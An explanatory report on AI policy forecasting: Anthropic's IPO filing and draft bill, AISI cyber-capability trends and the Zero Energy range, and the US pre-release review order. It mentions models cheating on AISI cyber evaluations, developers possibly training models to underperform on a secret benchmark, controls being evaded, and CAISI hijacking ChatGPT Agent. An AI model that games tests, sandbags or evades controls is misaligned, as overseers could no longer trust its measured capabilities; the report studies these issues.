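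*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. A developer that believes this will expect each honest report to put it at a disadvantage. It may keep publishing anyway, as Anthropic says it will continue its political advocacy, but a company with less of its reputation invested in safety might stop, which should interest officials who rely on companies to be candid.

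The filing also shows which government actions Anthropic is facing or thinks it could face. Stanciuc lists the court case over the Pentagon's designation, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for examining models before deployment, and possible antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The filing also warns that the Commerce Department could reimpose the export controls that forced the company to suspend its most advanced models in June.

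This last warning marks a change of mind, or at least of tone. Before the controls, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concern that users could bypass the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Outsiders did not forecast much better once the dispute had begun. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have seen intervention coming. He expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours, but the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. He also expected the same thing to happen again six weeks later. A government's interest in a powerful technology is easier to predict than its specific actions, but predicting that interest is not much help to customers whose model has just gone offline.

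Courts add further uncertainty. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon in August, Nolan reports, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, so they could forecast the ruling correctly and still be unable to predict the full damage.

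Anthropic says that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. This seems to concern the size of the possible loss more than its likelihood. It still bears on what the company expects from the law, because a company that can't insure against such a loss has a reason to ask legislators for a cap on damages or immunity. Anthropic's published proposal for federal law, described below, includes neither.

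Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the filing's political risks. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the filing may still omit a more specific risk, that the government could take control for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company is aiming for. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In Porcaro's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, and the government takes them all for $200 million. Basing compensation on the market price gives officials an incentive to damage the company first. If their restrictions halved the share price, the same shares would cost $100 million, unless a court made the government pay for the fall it had caused. Investors might therefore want to know how likely Anthropic thinks a seizure is, which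 they can't learn from a list of things that "could" happen. Porcaro's argument is not evidence that anybody in Washington is planning one.

Anthropic's prospectus also fits the February rewrite of its policy. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators embedded in the company, but will otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The company tells investors that policymakers may not adopt the regulation it advocates, and that this regulation could raise its costs, delay its models and slow its growth. Anthropic evidently sees a real chance that its competitors would not slow down with it, and has decided not to slow down alone.

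### What Anthropic wants from Congress

Developers' spending reveals more about what they expect governments to do. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase suggests that Anthropic thinks Congress might act, since it would have little reason to spend more on lobbying if it were sure Congress would do nothing.

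Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. In an accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", as Quartz (2026) reported on 11 June. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. The administration imposed its export controls on 12 June, between the framework and the bill, so comparing the two documents shows roughly what the company learned from being subject to those controls.

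The June framework would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which is exempt from the heavier duties in the state laws. The lower compute threshold would also cover a large company whose models take between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic suggests that a capability test might eventually have to replace one based on training cost, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

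Under the framework, a developer would have six months from the law's enactment to start engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, test the most capable models and publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the company. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that officials rate evaluators, randomly assign the best ones to developers, and explore licensing and pooled funding.

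Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account, says that under the October draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and the developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said the draft offered better access to information than a rival House bill. But he objected that it had no government licensing, so auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. His objection seems right, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

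An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, so an evaluator who saw something alarming in the first week of a two-month review might not have to report it for weeks. The June framework separately gives developers 15 days to report incidents, as California does.

Under the draft's harm standard, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. The state laws use similar figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers' frameworks and reports must cover, but the draft uses them to determine whether the government can block a release. Mother Jones objects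 that a model likely to kill only a few people would stay on the market. The wording Politico reported also does not specify how probable the harm must be. A model with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, but a judge might well not consider that risk imminent.

The June framework was more flexible. One option was a power to bar a developer from deploying more models until it had completed a missing or inadequate evaluation, without proof that disaster was near. The framework also counted automated AI research as a risk category, while the draft does not list it among the grounds for blocking a model.

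CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend a model, and no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Nathan Calvin, one of several critics quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that officials would have to show why no alternative to suspension could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

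The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework, and that complying with them should not make developers immune from state lawsuits. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz argue that the draft does not meet Anthropic's standard because it is weaker than the framework and, in places, than the state laws it would replace.

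The judge and the bar on other agencies look most like responses to Anthropic's own experience. Politico described the June controls as the product of "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department, which imposed those controls, act only by going to court. But the controls cannot be the origin of the idea, because Anthropic had listed court enforcement and equal treatment of developers as options earlier in June. By October, an option had become a requirement. The dispute with the Pentagon is a likelier origin, though the draft might not have prevented that dispute, because a department that refuses to buy a model has not suspended it.

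Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might reasonably prefer weaker emergency powers if they don't trust the executive branch to use such powers responsibly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. Both explanations imply much the same forecast, that a future administration might well use broad emergency powers against Anthropic in particular. A bill's tax, hiring and evaluation provisions can be fixed later, but a company that has lost its best models for three weeks will care most about who has the power to take them away again.

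### OpenAI's request and its opponents

OpenAI has also asked for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). By then it had rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cyber risk and disclosed that its agents had attacked another company. Those events may explain the urgency of the September call, but the blueprint came before them. By early June, OpenAI had apparently decided that a federal framework was likely or desirable enough to be worth shaping.

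Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged lower US barriers for openly downloadable models in August, according to Hindustan Times. In September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This example suggests that he would rather officials relied on companies' judgement, though he could oppose a slowdown and still accept some mandatory rules. A power to suspend models also poses a greater risk to developers that release them for download, because they cannot recall the copies.

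The timing of Anthropic's draft bill may be the best clue to what the company expects next. Congress was out of session until after the November midterms, and Mowshowitz suspects the company hopes to pass its bill in the weeks before the new members take their seats. The FRONTIER Act, already in the House, would let the government stop risky deployments, and Bullock considers it stronger than Anthropic's draft. He expects the bills introduced in the coming months to be more ambitious still. If Anthropic expects the same, it has a good reason to hurry, though Politico did not report any plan to introduce the draft.

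## How do governments forecast what AI developers will do?

Officials usually know less about a company's plans than the company knows about published laws. They try to make up for this by testing models, requiring reports, rehearsing future crises and using estimates from outside researchers. Most of these methods are much more useful for predicting what the next models will be able to do than for predicting what companies will do with them.

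### Testing by agreement

CAISI has renegotiated its August 2024 voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with three more developers, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI also has partnerships with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

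CAISI's newer agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. The results show what someone could do with a jailbroken or stolen copy, which is often what worries a government most.

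Some tests give a model a single problem, such as finding a flaw in a website. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an attack takes many steps. Testers also look for weaknesses in the products built around models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but did this testing on the released version. A short test before release could easily have ended with the first, mistaken conclusion.

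Testers often get access to a model only shortly before its release. AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model mid-month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Officials can warn a minister within a few days, but drafting a rule takes longer, so for slower responses like that they need to predict the abilities of models that don't exist yet.

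### How a trend becomes a warning

AISI's main forecasting tool is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI estimated would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI calculates this time horizon for the best model available at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to the results.

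In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) published that rate in a December press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

The difference is larger than it looks. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

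2^(12/d).

A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, so a 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold and would reach 94 minutes. An official who used the December press release to plan for 2026 would have expected less than half the growth that AISI's own February estimate implied.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon substantially exceeded both trends. A time horizon must double about 4.9 times to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, an eight-hour horizon would arrive around the start of 2029 at the November rate and in the late summer of 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, and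 Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but this result came more than a year before the date implied by even the faster rate.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out a single model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate did not depend heavily on any one past model, but it could not show that the next model would follow the same curve, and AISI said the curve was not a prediction.

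The figures also depend on how AISI runs the test. Experts had timed just over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated the times for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. Without that limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a success.

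Once models were near the top of the scale, AISI needed harder tests. Its earlier ranges lacked active defences, and AISI had concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the better-protected network of a research company. The model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no password. It must obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

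The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range, a cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in September, solved it in all 11 attempts that it completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

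AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the models, since better tools or a larger budget could improve their performance. But the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, and repeating the test could not correct for this because the fault was there throughout. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons.

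AISI's cyber forecasts were too low in November, in February and again with Zero Energy. According to a Romanian news report, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI acknowledged that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts even though it kept raising those forecasts. A forecaster with no systematic bias should err in both directions. Three errors in the same direction are not many, and they share much of the same evidence, but they are a good reason for officials to plan for faster progress than the latest central estimate.

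The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result the same day with a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to install security fixes within hours. In June, the cyber agencies of the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had already warned that the assumptions behind such analyses could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

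Haigh also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they lag the frontier by four to six months. A lag of that length after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would end between January and March 2027, so his forecast allows for a much longer one. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, based on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

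This forecast depends on whether companies choose to publish model weights, as well as on technical progress. A developer could train an Astra-like model but withhold the weights, perhaps because its own government objected, and AISI's tests can't measure how likely that is.

### Estimates from outside government

Governments can compare their own trends with those of independent researchers. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tracks software engineering tasks, which overlap with cyber work but are broader. AISI calculated from METR's data that horizons on those tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive cyber skills with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to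 The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Offensive cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, without Mythos Preview | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

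The three most recent estimates are fairly close, which makes it less likely that AISI's result comes from an unusual choice of tasks. But the estimates are not fully independent, because Lyptus based its study on METR's method and all three groups tested models from the same few companies. If human completion time is a poor guide to what is difficult for a model, all three estimates will be wrong.

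Outside researchers are also useful when there is no trend to extrapolate. AISI paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about their differing predictions for the automation of AI research and how to test for it. This matters to officials because automating its own research could make a company's earlier timetable useless, and the best evidence on whether that is happening is held inside the companies.

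### What companies have to report

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a developer must keep about a model, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documents cover the model's design, training data and compute, as well as evaluation results and adversarial testing for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

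Officials can learn from these documents how a company built a model and what its staff found when they tested it. Together with the early notice that the company must give before or during training, this could show them that a large model is coming and what its predecessor could do. But they still start from the company's account, and can't easily tell whether its staff skipped a test or gave up too early. If the company's information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can include source code. This makes the EU less dependent on developers' consent than the UK or CAISI, provided it has people who know what to look for.

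California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives the largest developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Most outside testers never see these summaries. If a company grew more worried from one summary to the next, OES might learn of a dangerous capability before any customer could use it.

However, OES gets a summary of the company's own assessment, and the company chooses the methods. Legislators also removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. There are good reasons for confidentiality, since a detailed account of what an unreleased model can do might help an attacker. But outside experts can't point out what a summary has missed, so OES must do all the checking itself.

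Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may file these summaries as a formality, even when nothing has changed, unless OES's analysis of them improves its understanding of risk. The objection is fair, although a report that nothing has changed can be informative if a later investigation shows that something had. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. One of their co-authors, Michael Chen, has since joined OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI. Because officials and companies draw on the same small group of specialists, they may well make the same mistakes in their forecasts.

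### Scenarios and tabletop exercises

Tests and reports start from existing models, so governments use scenarios and games to think about how companies might behave in situations that have not arisen yet.

The UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 alongside its 2023 paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. It developed them with experts from government, industry and academia. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. In one scenario, developers release powerful open-source models that behave unpredictably, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm. In another, technology companies keep control of capable but narrow systems, and their use at work leads to a public backlash. In a third, AI falls short of investors' expectations.

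These scenarios are useful for testing a policy. A licensing scheme for a few large companies might work well if those companies control the best systems, but fail if anybody can download those systems. The office presented the scenarios as possibilities, without probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The scenarios also don't show why a developer would choose one path over another, because the developer's choice is already fixed in each one.

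In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the US and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, and decide over several rounds what to develop and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races between the teams tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them, and the interests of companies and their governments were hard to align.

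The design assumes that companies compete to build transformative AI, so unsurprisingly, many games turn into races. The findings also come from the facilitators' observations, without a control group, and players have no investors, share price or employees who might resign. Even if companies had hidden a dangerous result in 30 of the 43 games, it would not mean that a real company has a 70 per cent chance of doing so. Officials can still use the games to find reactions they had not considered, such as a company asking for government protection against espionage instead of resisting government involvement.

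Governments can also run exercises in which companies play themselves. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held one with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, about a security incident involving an AI system. That exercise and a second one in September informed the agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which describes how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. An exercise like this can show whether people know whom to call. It is much weaker evidence that they would make the call if doing so might delay a product or bring a lawsuit. Companies that dislike working with the government can also decline to take part.

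### What officials assume companies will do

Officials rarely publish estimates of how likely a company is to comply, cooperate or move abroad. Most of the evidence of their expectations is indirect, as it is for companies, and comes from the text of laws and from officials' speeches.

Before passing SB 53, California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly analysis. They may have expected companies to comply even without a large fine, to protect their reputations. But they may also have needed to weaken the bill to pass it, a year after the governor had vetoed a stricter one, so the smaller fine is only modest evidence that they trusted companies to comply.

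*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the approach behind SB 53, calls the state "the epicenter of global AI innovation" and treats this as an opportunity to make policy. This assumes that companies will accept moderate rules rather than relocate. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or around 4 per cent. Few companies would leave a market as large as the EU over a cost that small. But the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the estimate did not cover the duties that frontier developers now face.

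In May 2023, the EU got a small test of the assumption that AI developers would not leave its market over regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Officials who had discounted the threat were right about the outcome, though legislators were still negotiating the text and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if it had been stricter.

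The UK has relied most openly on voluntary cooperation. In DSIT's December 2025 press release, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of "working directly with developers" to find and fix vulnerabilities before people use the systems widely. By October 2026 he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). He also said a major cyber attack on the UK, like a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems, was "likely, if not inevitable". The government was considering how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, which suggests that it no longer expected companies to report all of them.

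The prediction that companies would cooperate has held up well for testing. OpenAI let AISI test its most capable cyber models with their safeguards off, including one it had not yet released. But companies benefit from this kind of cooperation because government experts find flaws for them, and OpenAI says the work has strengthened its products. Officials would be unwise to conclude from this that a developer would also postpone a finished model for six months if asked.

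## How did the United States come to review models before release?

The move toward review began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at hacking. It gave the model to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. A restricted release lets defenders such as banks and software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything as good. But this head start depended on Anthropic's choice to hold the model back, and another developer with a similar model could have released it to everyone.

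### From Mythos to the June order

The White House took about two months to respond. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the order of 2 June to the Mythos announcement. In the weeks before the order, people in Washington were discussing an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The name refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

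One draft of the order reportedly provided for a 90-day review. Trump then called off a planned signing in May, saying he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials had another draft dated 24 May, nine days before he signed the final text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that a government index of withheld records describes that draft as including a discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do.

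The signed version, Executive Order 14409, offers a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The shorter period fits Trump's worry about delay, but the drafts remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the president, the companies or someone else pressed for it.

The order may use the word "voluntary" as much because of legal limits as because of the president's preference. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could lawfully have created a mandatory licence only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new law from Congress. A developer who took the word purely as a sign of restraint would therefore have read too much into it.

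Trump wrote in the order's opening section that his administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also wanted the "best and most secure technology" deployed rapidly. OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal rules that month. A statute would have been more durable than an order.

### What section 3 of the order says

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework. The Treasury secretary shared the task with the heads of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

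The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its own results. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

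Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump tells CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The process looks much like Anthropic's handling of Mythos, except that the government gets the model before the other partners and helps to pick them.

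The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order does not specify how long the banks have the model before its public release, so the public might wait until November even though the official review took no more than 30 days.

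Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, since GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range took less than two days. But AISI spent five months building that range, so testers would not have time to build a new test if a model proved too capable for the existing ones. The order also doesn't specify what happens if testers find something alarming near the end of the review, and it gives officials no power to extend the review or refuse a release.

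Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, because section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give their departments. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, its authority over exports, to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

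Commentators on both left and right concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said the order had established an involuntary preapproval system. Conner reached much the same conclusion for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He pointed out that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request two weeks after the action against Anthropic.

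They are right about the incentive. A developer thinking of declining a review has to consider what else the government might do, and now has an example of how expensive that can be. But the pressure comes mainly from powers outside the order, so most of it would remain if Trump revoked the order. CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part in a review, so outsiders can't check whether a company has ever declined one or what happened to it afterwards.

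The NYU Stern article is more optimistic about the order, arguing that the benchmark is the foundation a workable mandatory system would need because officials could use it to measure when a model had become dangerous. If that is right, developers should treat the benchmark as a clue to future law, despite the disclaimer in section 3(c), because Congress could write a licensing requirement around an existing test much faster than it could commission a new one.

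### Planning around a secret threshold

A developer can ask the government whether the review applies to a particular model, but it can't read the threshold and work out the answer itself. It may have to build much of the model before anybody can tell, whereas the compute thresholds in the EU and state laws let a developer find out earlier.

Developers can estimate the threshold from the NSA director's decisions. Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on its own cyber test. If the director designates a model that scored 70 but not one that scored 40, the threshold probably lies somewhere in between. A decision on a third model, with a score of 55, would halve the range. This works only if the NSA's test ranks the models in roughly the same order and the threshold doesn't change. The order directs officials to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they may well change the threshold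 as models improve.

A company that releases several strong models a year could make decent guesses from earlier answers, but a start-up with its first large model would have none. The start-up might not have seen the framework either. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Customers and investors know even less, since they may depend on a model's release date without knowing whether the developer has asked for a determination.

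The threshold for review is secret, but people familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would focus on top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software, according to Semafor's *View*, a column on the framework. A developer well behind the frontier could therefore be fairly relaxed for now. A developer at the frontier could use its own safety framework as a rough substitute for the threshold. If its staff have rated a model's cyber capabilities as dangerous, it would be sensible to leave time in the release schedule for a government review.

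### The argument over secrecy

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that a meeting with industry would follow the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

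The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks could reveal hacking methods the NSA uses or unpatched software flaws. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation without making the model less dangerous. Foreign governments might also learn which capabilities the United States can and cannot detect.

The Semafor column adds that the review is mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of upcoming capabilities. This could help with both offensive and defensive cyber operations, which a government would want to keep private anyway. The columnist also suspects there is little to hide yet, because the science of evaluating models is so young. The government's index gives this some support, since it lists the framework as only seven pages long, which is enough for a procedure but probably not for a detailed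 technical standard.

The critics mostly accept that some of this has to stay classified. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, calls security review before release reasonable in principle. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she points out that US export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. Encryption sellers could look up the key length at which the rules applied, and hardware makers could look up the performance figure, without learning how the government assessed either. She proposes a similar public screen for AI, based on compute or capability, with the detailed tests kept classified.

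Her proposal would make planning much easier, but the comparison with encryption is imperfect because hacking ability has no unit as easy to count as the length of a key. A public screen would probably have to rely on compute, which would leave gaps, or on a loose description of capabilities that developers and officials could interpret differently. Even so, officials could publish the timetable, the possible outcomes and a way to contest a designation without revealing any test questions. I have seen no security argument for keeping those details secret.

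The Federation of American Scientists worries instead that nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake, because the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The article also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems the easier recommendation to defend, because the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

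Early access could be valuable enough to attract favouritism. Conner imagines a president granting it to one political party's national committee before an election and refusing the other party's, or delaying one company's model while letting a rival's through. He has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the partners and criteria are secret.

### GPT-6 Astra goes through the review

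OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent test of the finished framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the highest level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defines Critical as meaning that a model could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to be rated Critical.

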